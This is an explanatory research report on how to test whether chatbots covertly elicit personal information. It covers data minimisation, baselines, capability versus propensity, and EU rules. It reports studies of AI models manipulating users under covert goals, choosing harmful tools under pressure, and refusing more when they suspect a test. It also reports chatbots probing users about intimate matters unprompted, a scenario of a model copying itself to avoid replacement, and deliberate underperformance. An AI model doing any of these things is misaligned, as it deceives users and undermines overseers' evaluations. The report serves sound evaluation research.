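*Power of Words* left answers unchecked to protect participants' anonymity. A tester can check them without outside records by waiting until participants know the study's real purpose, then showing them the items from their own conversation and asking them to mark each as true, vague or false. Participants would not have to give the correct answer. Some may still lie, but this would at least produce an estimate for every category.

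False answers should stay in the results, in a separate column, because they show that the chatbot sought the information but didn't get it. Vague answers also need their own column, because an answer like "a small city in the north" could still help to identify someone if it is true. Zhan and colleagues point to research suggesting that language models can infer further details about people even from partial or inaccurate information.

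### What the task needed

A chatbot that gives tax advice needs to know the user's income, so a high count of personal details may only show that it did its job. The tester needs to separate the information the task required from the rest. The General Data Protection Regulation calls the rule against collecting more than a purpose requires "data minimisation". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold no more.

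Applied to chatbots, this gives a definition of excess:

*excess = personal information the chatbot sought − personal information the task needed*

The definition covers what the chatbot sought, whether or not the user answered. A diagnosis that someone volunteers while asking for a recipe does not count as excess, but an unneeded question about their health does, even if they ignore it. A tester can separately count how much of the excess the chatbot obtained. *PrivacySkills* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, scoring whether they avoid unnecessary access to personal data as well as whether they leak it.

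Zhou and colleagues turned data minimisation into a procedure for the messages users write. Their program finds the personal details in a message and can keep each one, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or delete it. It then solves this problem:

*maximise privacy, subject to usefulness of the reply ≥ a set minimum*

The program starts from the most heavily censored version of the message and restores details one step at a time. It stops at the first version that gets an acceptable reply from the model. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judges whether that reply is as good as the reply to the original message. The information in that version is an estimate of the minimum the task needs.

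The results depended heavily on which model was answering. On 315 messages from real chatbot conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed 5.7% in their original form. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do without 19.3% and needed 69.7% unchanged. The small model may not have used all those details, since gaps in a message could have confused it. Even so, if a tester measured need separately for each chatbot, a more capable model could get a worse excess score than a less capable one for asking the same questions. Using one reference model for every chatbot avoids this.

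The procedure also puts deleted names back into the reply before judging it. A name the user wants at the bottom of a letter counts as unnecessary, because the model can leave a blank for it. This is a reasonable estimate of what the model has to see, but the finished letter still needs the name.

A tester could adapt the method by deleting a user's answer to a personal question, rerunning the rest of the conversation and asking people whether the advice got worse. Asking a model which details a task needs is less reliable. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the models usually kept more than the search had found necessary, often making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

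### Needed information can still go to the wrong place

Data minimisation concerns how much information an organisation collects, while contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, concerns whether information moves in a way that fits its setting. Her paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* explains that privacy norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which it moves. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) gives consent, confidentiality and purpose as examples of this condition. When a patient tells a pre-appointment chatbot how much they drink, and the chatbot passes this to the doctor in confidence, the information goes where the patient would expect. If it goes to the patient's employer instead, this breaks the norm, even though the conversation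 is identical.

Researchers often use contextual integrity to measure how much "private" information a model leaks or collects. In *Position* (2025), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that this misapplies the theory, and quote Nissenbaum's statement that contextual integrity does not equate privacy with secrecy or data minimisation. Scoring whether a chatbot needed information can therefore give a different result from scoring whether the information flow was appropriate. The question about drinking counts as needed even if the answer goes somewhere inappropriate, while a companion chatbot's question about the user's day may be unneeded but appropriate. A tester should not treat a low excess score as proof that a chatbot respects privacy, and should record where each answer goes whenever that is known.

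### Who decides what a task needs?

The company behind a chatbot has an interest in calling everything necessary. Li and Xu's software uses the technical description of each outside service to determine which details the service needs. If the description does not specify a minimum, the software treats every compulsory field as necessary. An operator could exploit this by marking everything as necessary, so the software flags such descriptions as suspicious.

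Official bodies can disagree about whether a company needs even one piece of personal information. The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release from the EU's highest court, concerns a French rail company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The French regulator saw no infringement and rejected a complaint in 2021. The court took a stricter view, holding that a detail is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to performing it. The company could greet everyone with a neutral phrase, so collecting titles to personalise its messages did not meet that test.

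Under the court's reasoning, testers can treat a detail as unnecessary if the chatbot could do the job properly with something less intrusive. This does not settle how well the chatbot must do the job. For example, it could write a fitness plan without knowing the user's weight, but the plan would probably be worse. Users' opinions do not settle it either, since people may be happy to share things that a task does not need. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) adds that laws do not always match social norms, and that individual preferences can miss the collective side of privacy.

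No one can say definitively what information a task needs, so at least two people with no stake in the product should classify it before anyone reads a transcript. For each task, they should list what is needed, what would merely help, and what is unnecessary. The tester can then calculate how much unneeded information the chatbot obtained, once counting the helpful details as needed and once not, and publish the list with any disagreements.

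### Subtracting the baseline

Attributable disclosure is the part of a total that remains after subtracting what people disclose to the benign baseline:

*attributable disclosure = mean under test − mean under the benign baseline, on matched tasks*

The tester can apply this to any of the counts above, such as all items, true items or excess items. If the tasks are matched, both groups bring the same kinds of request, so one list of needs applies to both. Neither trial quite allows this, because participants in London chose their own topics and *Power of Words* had no benign baseline.

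The difference between groups cannot show whether a particular user would have mentioned a particular fact anyway. A difference in means also needs a margin of error, calculated across people rather than items, because ten facts from one talkative person are not ten independent results. Because the counts in the London trial were so unevenly spread, the researchers used a statistical test that compares ranks instead of averages. Such a test can show that one group tends to disclose more, but not how much more.

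Conversation length complicates the comparison. Suppose a benign chatbot obtains one item in four turns on average, and a warm data-collecting chatbot obtains six items in twelve turns. The attributable disclosure is five items. At the benign chatbot's rate, twelve turns would have produced three items, so two of the five come from the longer conversation and three from a higher rate of disclosure.

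Dividing the amount of information disclosed by the number of turns removes the effect of conversation length. This is appropriate if the extra turns were caused by something like slow or confusing answers, but not if the chatbot's warmth kept people talking, because the extra turns are then part of how it obtained the information. Dividing by turns also assumes that people disclose at a steady rate, which they may not. Testers should report both the total disclosed when users can leave whenever they like and the comparison at a fixed number of turns. *Power of Words* recorded the number of turns and the time spent, which is the minimum needed to examine the effect of length.

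### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented averages per conversation. Users ask three chatbots for advice on changing jobs. The benign chatbot obtains one item, which is true and necessary. A blunt chatbot obtains 10 items, but half are false, leaving 5 true ones. A warm chatbot obtains 7 items, of which 5% are false, leaving 6.65 true ones.

The warm chatbot mostly asks about the user's work, and the task needed 3 of the true items it obtained. The blunt chatbot asks for names, ages and cities, so the task needed only 0.5 of the true items it obtained. The warm chatbot also obtained 3.65 true items that the task didn't need. Of these, 0.65 are sensitive, such as a health problem that makes the current job difficult, while none of the blunt chatbot's unneeded true items are sensitive.

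| What the tester counts | Benign | Blunt | Warm | Which obtains more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1 | 10 | 7 | Blunt |
| True items | 1 | 5 | 6.65 | Warm |
| True items the task did not need | 0 | 4.5 | 3.65 | Blunt |
| The same, with sensitive items counting four times | 0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | Warm |
| The same, with sensitive items counting twice | 0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | Blunt |

Subtracting the benign column gives the attributable disclosure, which for true items is 4 with the blunt chatbot and 5.65 with the warm one. Both chatbots have the same baseline, so the subtraction never changes their order, but the other scoring choices change it repeatedly. The last two rows differ only in the weight for sensitive items, and the order reverses at a weight of about 2.3, so a tester who picked the weight after seeing the results could make either chatbot look worse.

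### A profile or a single score?

A reader who saw only the fourth row would conclude that the warm chatbot is worse, without knowing that this result depends on a weight. All the rows together show that the blunt chatbot asks for more information that it does not need, while the warm one gets more honest answers and a few more serious ones. These problems call for different remedies. A full profile would give how much excess information each chatbot sought and obtained in every category, the shares of false and uncheckable answers, the baseline figures and the length of the conversations. Tactics, and whether users notice, need separate scores.

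There is a reasonable case for a single score. An app store has to either accept or reject a chatbot, and a developer comparing fifty versions can't debate a table of results for each. A profile also lets every company advertise the row in which its product does best. People who use a profile to make a decision have to weigh its rows against one another anyway, and may do so inconsistently or without saying how. A published formula at least lets others criticise the weights.

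These arguments are stronger for making decisions than for reporting research. Researchers can publish the profile, and anyone who needs a single score for a decision can calculate it with weights fixed in advance. Some results should stay out of the sum because good results elsewhere could cancel them out. For example, a chatbot that asks for a password the task does not need should fail, even if it collects nothing else.

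## How can a test separate what a model can do from what it tends to do?

Readers need to know a chatbot's instructions to interpret a count of personal details. In the London trial, the same three models seldom asked for personal information under ordinary system prompts but often did under others. Describing the results from only one kind of prompt would mislead readers about how the models behave.

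### Two definitions and two errors

A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, unless conditions were unfavourable. Its propensities are how it tends to behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) draw this distinction in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* and point out that a model can know how to do something and still refrain.

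For covert elicitation, capability is how much personal information a model obtains when it tries to do so without revealing that aim. Propensity is how often and how strongly it seeks such information under stated conditions without being told to. The conditions matter because a model might ask few unneeded questions in conversations about recipes but many in conversations about relationships.

A model that elicits personal information when instructed to may not tend to do so otherwise. The London results, for example, provide little evidence of how the same models behave in a product whose deployer has no interest in phone numbers.

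The opposite error is to assume that a model can't do something because it doesn't do it by default. Suppose a provider tests its model as shipped, finds that it hardly ever asks unneeded questions, and concludes that it would be bad at getting people to reveal personal information. A deployer could then change the system prompt and make the chatbot behave very differently, as the London researchers did.

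Confusing what a model can do with what it tends to do can lead to the wrong remedy. If a model can elicit personal information but does so only when instructed, the main risk comes from deployers, and the provider can check their system prompts or train the model to refuse such instructions. If the model seeks the information unprompted, policing deployers won't help, and the provider has to change the model.

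Even under instruction, a success rate mixes ability with willingness:

*success rate under instruction = share of conversations in which the model complies × success rate when it complies*

Two hypothetical models each obtain a phone number in 24% of conversations. The first complies with the instruction to seek the number 30% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those conversations, while the second always complies and succeeds in 24%. The first is far more capable, and anyone who removed its safeguards could more than triple its success rate. Testers should therefore report refusals separately and, where possible, also test a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

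Asking a model whether it would request a phone number it didn't need is much easier than testing whether it does, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such questions are a poor guide to behaviour. A questionnaire states the important facts in a few lines and usually offers a short list of answers, whereas a deployed system has to pick out what matters from long and untidy input. In one of their examples, a model is asked directly whether it would copy itself to avoid replacement. In the realistic version, news of the replacement appears in an email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.

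They focus mainly on AI agents, which can act through software tools, and describe their evidence as preliminary. But the argument also applies to a chatbot twenty messages into a conversation about exams, where nothing indicates that privacy is at stake. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, add that a test of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the test's design. Testers should therefore watch what a model does in conversation.

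### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

The most complete template for such a test is the study that Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It consists of nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, this was their support for a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

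- **Explicit steering.** Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a covert goal but no instructions to use those cues, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **No AI.** Participants read a set of cards whose arguments favoured one side.

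Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

Explicit steering raised the share of responses containing manipulative cues in the policy conversations from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the two versions of the model differed much less in their effects on people. In the policy experiments, both versions outperformed the cards on three of the four outcome measures and did not differ significantly from each other on any of them. In finance, explicit steering strengthened people's existing beliefs more often, but it was no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to commit money.

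The results were different again for health, where explicit steering reversed more people's preferences than either other condition did. People who talked to the non-explicitly steered model were less likely to strengthen their preference than people who read the cards.

With about 1,100 people per condition in each domain, a difference as large as the one in cues would probably have shown up, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two conditions are equal. The frequency of manipulative cues was therefore a poor guide to how much people changed, and a test that measured only one could not have revealed the other.

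Some cues may even have backfired. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model may also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

The 8.8% figure measures how often the model used manipulative cues once it had a covert goal, not how often it would try to persuade or manipulate anyone without one. The researchers had also told it not to deceive people, so some cues, such as false promises, broke an instruction as well as revealing a tendency.

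The cards are a weaker part of the design because they differ from the model in many ways besides lacking a hidden goal, and they were not equally persuasive in every domain. In the health experiments they were presented as focus group reviews and worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the model seemed less effective there. For covert elicitation, a comparison without AI would have the same problem as the web form in the London trial, so a benign baseline is fairer.

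Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour, not disclosure. The gap between how often a model tries and how well it succeeds may be smaller for disclosure, since users will rarely reveal anything about a subject the chatbot never raises. But in the London trial, how often the reciprocal chatbots tried also did not match how well they succeeded, so testers should measure both.

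Results may not carry over between countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US, while the British and American groups were often similar. A model's ability to elicit personal information depends on who its users are, so a tester should state which population an estimate describes.

### A ladder of conditions

Akbulut and colleagues' two steering conditions cover only models with a covert goal. A test of covert elicitation needs more conditions to show what a model does without such a goal. The conditions below start with an ordinary task and gradually give the model more reason to collect personal information.

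| Condition | What the model receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | A task that needs no personal facts | Does the model ask out of habit? |
| Needed facts | A task that needs some personal facts | Does it stop at what the task needs? |
| Incentive | The same task, plus a reason why knowing the user would be useful | Does it seek more when more would pay? |
| Covert goal | The same task, plus an instruction to obtain certain details without revealing the aim | Does it comply, and how does it go about it? |
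| Covert goal with tactics | The same as above, plus tactics to use | How much could a determined deployer obtain? |

The first three conditions measure propensity, and the last mainly measures capability. The condition that gives the model a covert goal but no tactics measures both. The model is told to collect information, so doing so is compliance. But it isn't told how, so flattering the user or inventing a reason for asking shows its own tendency.

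The task stays the same from the second condition onwards, so the tester can use the second condition as the benign baseline and subtract its result from that of each later condition. The first condition uses different tasks, so its total cannot be compared with the others, but the amount of unneeded information the model sought can be.

The incentive condition is the hardest to write because the system prompt must give the model a reason to get to know customers without telling it to. For example, the prompt could mention that the company earns more from customers who return. An instruction to learn as much as possible about customers belongs in a condition with more explicit prompting.

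Research on other risks suggests that this condition is worth including. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks in areas such as cybersecurity, each with a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. Using either tool took no special skill, so the choice reflected inclination more than ability. Models chose the harmful tool more often under pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate reached 79%.

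However, the safe tool returned an error whenever a model used it correctly. A model that used only the safe tool could not finish its task, so the experiment measured what models do when the safe tool fails. They may behave much better when it works.

A test can give a chatbot two ways to complete the same task, one of which requires more personal information. For example, a chatbot looking for nearby pharmacies could ask for the user's district or their full home address and get the same list either way. The tester would then vary only how much the company running the chatbot stands to gain from having the address. If the chatbot asks for the address more often as the gain increases, the reason cannot be that it is unable to do the task another way.

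Wording also affects the results. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools in 15.8% of cases when their names sounded harmful and in 59.3% when the same tools had harmless names, even though the tools' descriptions carried the same warnings both times. A model might similarly avoid an action described as collecting personal data but take the same action when the description is blander. Testers should word each condition in several ways and report how much the results vary.

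If the goal is covert, the tester also has to decide whether to forbid deception, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Forbidding it tests whether the model respects a limit, while omitting the ban shows which tactics the model uses when unrestricted. In either case, some users should ask the chatbot why it is asking for the information. A model with a hidden goal and orders not to deceive can't easily satisfy both when asked this, so its answer will show which it prioritizes.

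Giving a model tactics does not guarantee that it will obtain more personal information, as the reciprocal chatbots' lower totals in the London trial suggest. If a model obtains more without prescribed tactics, the higher figure is the better estimate of its capability, because capability is what it can do at its best.

The invented figures below show why a test needs more than one condition. They give the share of conversations in which each model tries to obtain information the task does not need.

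| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 2% | 6% |
| Needed facts | 3% | 15% |
| Incentive | 4% | 48% |
| Covert goal | 90% | 55% |
| Covert goal with tactics | 95% | 58% |

Model A rarely pries unless instructed to, but it nearly always follows that instruction. Model B often refuses an explicit instruction to pry, but it pries much more when given a commercial reason to learn about the user. A tester who used only explicit instructions would rate A as more dangerous. A company with honest intentions could then choose B and end up with the more intrusive product.

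Neither the London trial nor *Power of Words* included an incentive condition. Such a condition would reflect the situation of many companies, which have a commercial reason to know their users but have never told a chatbot to deceive them.

### Asking too little and asking too much

A chatbot can fail by asking for too little personal information as well as too much, whereas on most safety tests less of the bad behaviour is always better. A chatbot that never asks can't fill in a visa application or find out that a user with a headache has also hit their head. It has to ask enough to do its job without prying.

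Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, developed a mathematical model for tendencies of this sort. It extends item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they get right. For a capability, the standard formula is:

*P = σ(a(θ − b))*

*P* is the probability of success, *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* controls how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, *σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))*, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability of success always rises with ability.

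For a tendency, *θ* stands for its strength, and each task has a lower limit *b_l* and an upper limit *b_u*:

*P = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ))*

The first σ term is close to 1 when the tendency is well above the lower limit, and the second is close to 1 when the tendency is well below the upper limit. Their product is high only when both terms are high, so the curve is hill-shaped. If *r* is half the width of the band, *a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1* makes the sides steeper when the band is narrow, and *A = 1 ÷ σ(a′r)²* makes the peak exactly 1.

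To apply this to personal questions, let 0 mean that a chatbot asks for about what the task needs, with positive values for asking more and negative values for asking less. Suppose a task has limits of −1 and 1, and *a* is 1. Then *r* is 1, *a′* is *e* (about 2.72) and *A* is about 1.14, which gives these probabilities of success:

| Tendency to ask (θ) | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
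| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.005 |

The chatbot succeeds slightly more than half the time at the upper limit, and success soon becomes unlikely beyond it. The curve is symmetrical, so a chatbot at −3, which hardly asks anything, does as badly as one at 3.

Real tasks would often have lopsided limits. A recipe is only slightly worse if the chatbot asks nothing, so its lower limit might be −3 and its upper limit 0.5. A chatbot filling in a visa form could ask some extra questions but could skip very few necessary ones. To estimate a chatbot's tendency, a tester would give it many tasks with different limits, record where it succeeded, and find the value of *θ* that makes those results most likely. If it did well on tasks with an upper limit of 2 but badly on those with an upper limit of 0.5, its tendency would probably lie between the two.

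This works only if the definition of success includes restraint. A recipe is just as good after an unneeded question about the user's family, so a tester who judged only the recipe would never count asking too much as a failure. The upper limit would then have no effect, and the formula would reduce to the one for capability. Before testing, the tester needs a list of the information each task requires and a rule for how much more the chatbot can ask for before it fails.

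A chatbot can also elicit information covertly while staying inside the band, for example by asking only one unneeded question and lying about the reason. The model measures only how much a chatbot asks, so concealment needs a separate score. A single value of *θ* could also hide the fact that a chatbot asks too little on official forms and too much about relationships.

The example above applies the formula to personal questions only as an illustration, and its limits are invented. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four other tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They prompted models from six families towards one extreme or the other and gave them easy multiple-choice questions, so that lack of ability would not affect the results. GPT-4.1 set each question's limits using a written rubric.

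The tendencies estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks that had been held back. Combining tendencies with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone, which supports measuring both. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about short descriptions and fixed answers apply here too, and a tendency found in multiple-choice answers may not appear in a long conversation.

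### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied this in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected 500 answers to each of 55 harmful requests that were particularly likely to make the model mention a test.

The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 79.8% when it suspected a safety test, and 42.6% when it thought the test was about its abilities. Some requests may have provoked both more suspicion and more refusals. Giving every request equal weight narrows the gap, raising the refusal rate to 38.8% when the reasoning did not mention a test and lowering it to 73.6% when the model suspected a safety test.

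A further experiment suggests that the suspicion itself affected how often the model refused. Zhuang and Aranguri took answers in which the model had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning, and let it continue. The model refused 21.9 percentage points more often when the new sentence was about someone testing its ability to refuse than when it was about someone testing its ability to follow complex instructions.

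The experiments concerned harmful requests, and mostly a single model. They don't show that a chatbot asks fewer personal questions when it suspects a test, but such suspicion could affect results across the whole ladder. A model with a covert goal may refuse if it suspects a safety test, and so appear less capable than it is. If it suspects a test of instruction-following, it may comply more readily than it would in ordinary use. Without a covert goal, a model that suspects a test might avoid personal questions and look more restrained than it usually is.

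Conditions with a covert goal are probably the easiest for a model to recognise, since an instruction to collect phone numbers in secret looks like part of a safety test. Testers can make the rest of the system prompt resemble a real product's, including details about tone and opening hours. They can also read the model's reasoning, where it is available, and report results separately for conversations in which the model mentioned a test. They will still miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down, which is one reason to study released products as well.

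### How much a clean result can exclude

One convincing success is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it has no tendency to do something is much harder, because any number of clean conversations is compatible with a low enough rate. If a behaviour does not occur in *n* independent conversations, the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

*highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n*

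If a test finds no covert elicitation in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be 1%. After 3,000 such conversations, it could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would have a thousand cases daily. Comparing two low rates also takes large samples. A tester needs about 2,300 conversations in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

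The conversations also have to be independent, because repeating one scenario thousands of times mostly measures how the model behaves in that scenario. Zhuang and Aranguri collected 27,500 answers from the unmodified model, but some of their estimates had wide margins of error because the answers came from only 55 requests. A tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more about a rare tendency from many different tasks than from many repetitions of a few.

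Large samples are expensive with human participants. Simulated users are cheaper, but Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative cues in synthetic conversations than in those with people. The amount of testing should also depend on the potential harm. Running 3,000 conversations to detect a 0.1% rate of unneeded questions would be justified if the questions were about passwords, but may not be if they were about hobbies.

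### What European rules ask providers to measure

The EU's AI Act regulates manipulation mainly by its results. Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 prohibits "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Guidance from the European Commission confirms that these bans also apply to AI agents. A chatbot that tricks people into revealing their home town might never reach that threshold, so the ban gives providers little reason to measure minor cases.

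The Act also places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

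The Code lists capabilities, such as the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive", separately from propensities, such as a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways. But its rule on testing covers "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" leaves providers some choice. Affordances include a model's access to tools. Providers must use capabilities to define the risk levels used to decide whether a model is acceptable, but including propensities is optional.

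The Code's detailed requirements fit the ladder quite well. Testers must put as much effort into getting a model to perform as a likely misuser would, which corresponds to the condition with a covert goal and tactics. They must also match how people are expected to use the model, which corresponds to the conditions without a covert goal. The Code calls for measures against models that deliberately underperform, and for enough staff and money to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. It also mentions large samples and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation.

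Covert elicitation is not one of the risks that every provider under the Code must assess. The closest risk on that list is harmful manipulation, which concerns the beliefs and behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, particularly when people can't reasonably detect the influence. Privacy and personal data appear only among the examples that providers must consider when they look for other risks, so a provider could consider them and decide not to test for covert elicitation.

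The Code also calls for providers to keep gathering information about a model's tendencies after its release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Commission's AI Office and companies that had signed the Code discussed how evidence from real use could complement earlier tests. Such evidence could be especially useful for detecting rare tendencies, because people have far more conversations with a released product than any trial includes.

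Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it when its manipulative capabilities would let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The framework treats this as a misuse risk. Propensity matters more in its misalignment rules, which let the company accept a model that is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

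A capability threshold for misuse makes sense when the danger is a person with bad intentions, who will supply the instructions. It is less suitable for a chatbot that seeks information nobody told it to collect. A model with only modest skill at getting people to disclose personal information would stay below the threshold even if it asked every user for details the task did not need.

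## Do chatbots in ordinary use seek personal information without being told to?

There is little direct evidence on how often released chatbots ask for personal information that a task does not need, and most of it comes from studies of other topics. The evidence is also easy to misread, because a transcript shows what a chatbot asked but not why it asked or what happens to the answer. For example, if a sleep-advice app asks whether the user lives alone, the model may have learned to ask such questions in training, or the deployer may have told it to ask. In either case, the company may store the answer for years or delete it the same day.

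### General assistants

The best available figure comes from the London trial, where in 84.9% of conversations with the benign chatbots, the chatbot rarely requested personal data. About 125 people talked to these chatbots, so roughly 19 were asked more often. Zhan and colleagues coded how often the chatbots asked, but not whether the task needed the answer, so some of those questions may have been reasonable. The models also refused when the researchers plainly told them to ask users for personal information, which suggests that their developers had trained them to avoid asking.

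However, no company was trying to get these users to return or sell them anything, so the figure is weak evidence of what commercial assistants do today.

Some users say commercial assistants ask them many questions. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who had used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health. Participants felt that the chatbots' follow-up questions led them to disclose more than they did to other tools. One said, "ChatGPT is the only place where it would proactively ask me for information".

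Both findings can be true. A woman who asks why her period is late will get a better answer if the chatbot knows whether she takes hormonal contraception, so a model might ask far more in this setting than in open-ended chat. We can't tell from the participants' accounts how many of the questions were unnecessary. But many people do discuss such subjects with chatbots. In the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 47% of 300 American ChatGPT users said they discussed health and wellness with it, and 35.3% said they discussed their personal finances. An audit that used only recipes and small talk would miss the conversations where personal questions are most natural.

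Some incident reports also describe chatbots asking personal questions unprompted. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) coded 482 incidents involving language models or chatbots from two public databases. In some, an assistant suddenly asked whether it could ask a question, then probed for names, relationships or mental health. The researchers call this "unprompted intimacy probing". They created a category only when several incidents from different sources showed the same pattern. Incident databases contain only what someone thought worth reporting, so they are evidence that this happens but not of how often.

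Memory features could make an assistant ask fewer personal questions, because it has already stored details such as a user's diet, or more, because it can reuse each answer for months. Advertising also gives the company a reason to want the answers. Shi and colleagues cite reports that conversational search services were testing adverts in the form of "sponsored follow-up questions". These need not ask for personal information, but companies that can sell follow-up questions have a commercial reason to choose their topics.

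### Companion apps

Research on companionship has mostly measured the warmth of models' replies rather than the questions in them. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four general-purpose models with 368 prompts designed to bring out companionship behaviours. In every model, replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that maintained boundaries. A reinforcing reply may include a personal question, but it may also offer only sympathy.

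*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked 14 human-like behaviours in conversations with simulated users. The models mainly showed relationship-building behaviours, such as empathy and validation, and most of the 14 first appeared only after several turns. If personal questions follow the same pattern, an audit that scores only one reply will find few of them.

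Users of companion apps notice the chatbot encouraging them to talk about themselves. Chiu and Foote cite earlier research in which users described a growing, friendship-like intimacy that came partly from this encouragement.

Brookings (2026), a US think tank, warns parents that a tool that frequently asks children questions, or prompts them to share feelings, may be collecting especially sensitive information. This is sensible advice for parents, who can see little beyond the questions. An auditor should check what a tool asks separately from what it stores, because an app can log everything a user types without asking any questions, or ask many and delete the answers.

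Only the companies can supply some of the missing facts. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven of them to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm, and use or share personal information from conversations.

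The companies' answers to the FTC could show whether a company profits when users talk for longer or reveal more. The FTC's published list of questions does not cover how often characters ask personal questions, although its questions about developing characters are closely related. The FTC issued the orders under a power to study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The agency does not seem to have published a report so far. It has since begun a broader inquiry, which CBS News covered in September 2026 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

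### Custom chatbots

Researchers can study some of the data requests made by deployers of custom chatbots without talking to the chatbots. OpenAI lets builders of these chatbots, called GPTs, connect them to outside services through "Actions", which specify the data each service receives. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) gathered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more items of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy.

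These figures describe the deployers' software and do not show that the models tend to seek personal information without being told to. An Action that books flights may well need ten pieces of data, some as harmless as a date. A chatbot that asks for each one is doing what the deployer designed it to do, and the user can usually see why it asks. The low rate of disclosure is more serious, but an incomplete privacy policy does not mean that the chatbot hides its reason for asking.

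A study of Actions would also miss any GPT that has hidden instructions to ask for personal details but no Action.

### What companies keep

A user's answer to a chatbot's idle question can do as much harm as one the chatbot was instructed to obtain, if the company keeps and then exposes it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* gives the example of WotNot, a chatbot provider that left over 340,000 private chat logs in an unprotected cloud system in 2024. In 2025, researchers discovered that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by mistake, some containing passport numbers and medical records.

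*Tracking Conversations* (2026) shows how to study data handling separately from what the chatbot asks. The researchers typed the same message, "pregnancy test near me", into 20 chatbot websites and examined how each site tracked the conversation. They repeated the test in private mode on sites that offered one. Because the message was always the same, differences in exposure between the sites could not come from users typing more on some than on others.

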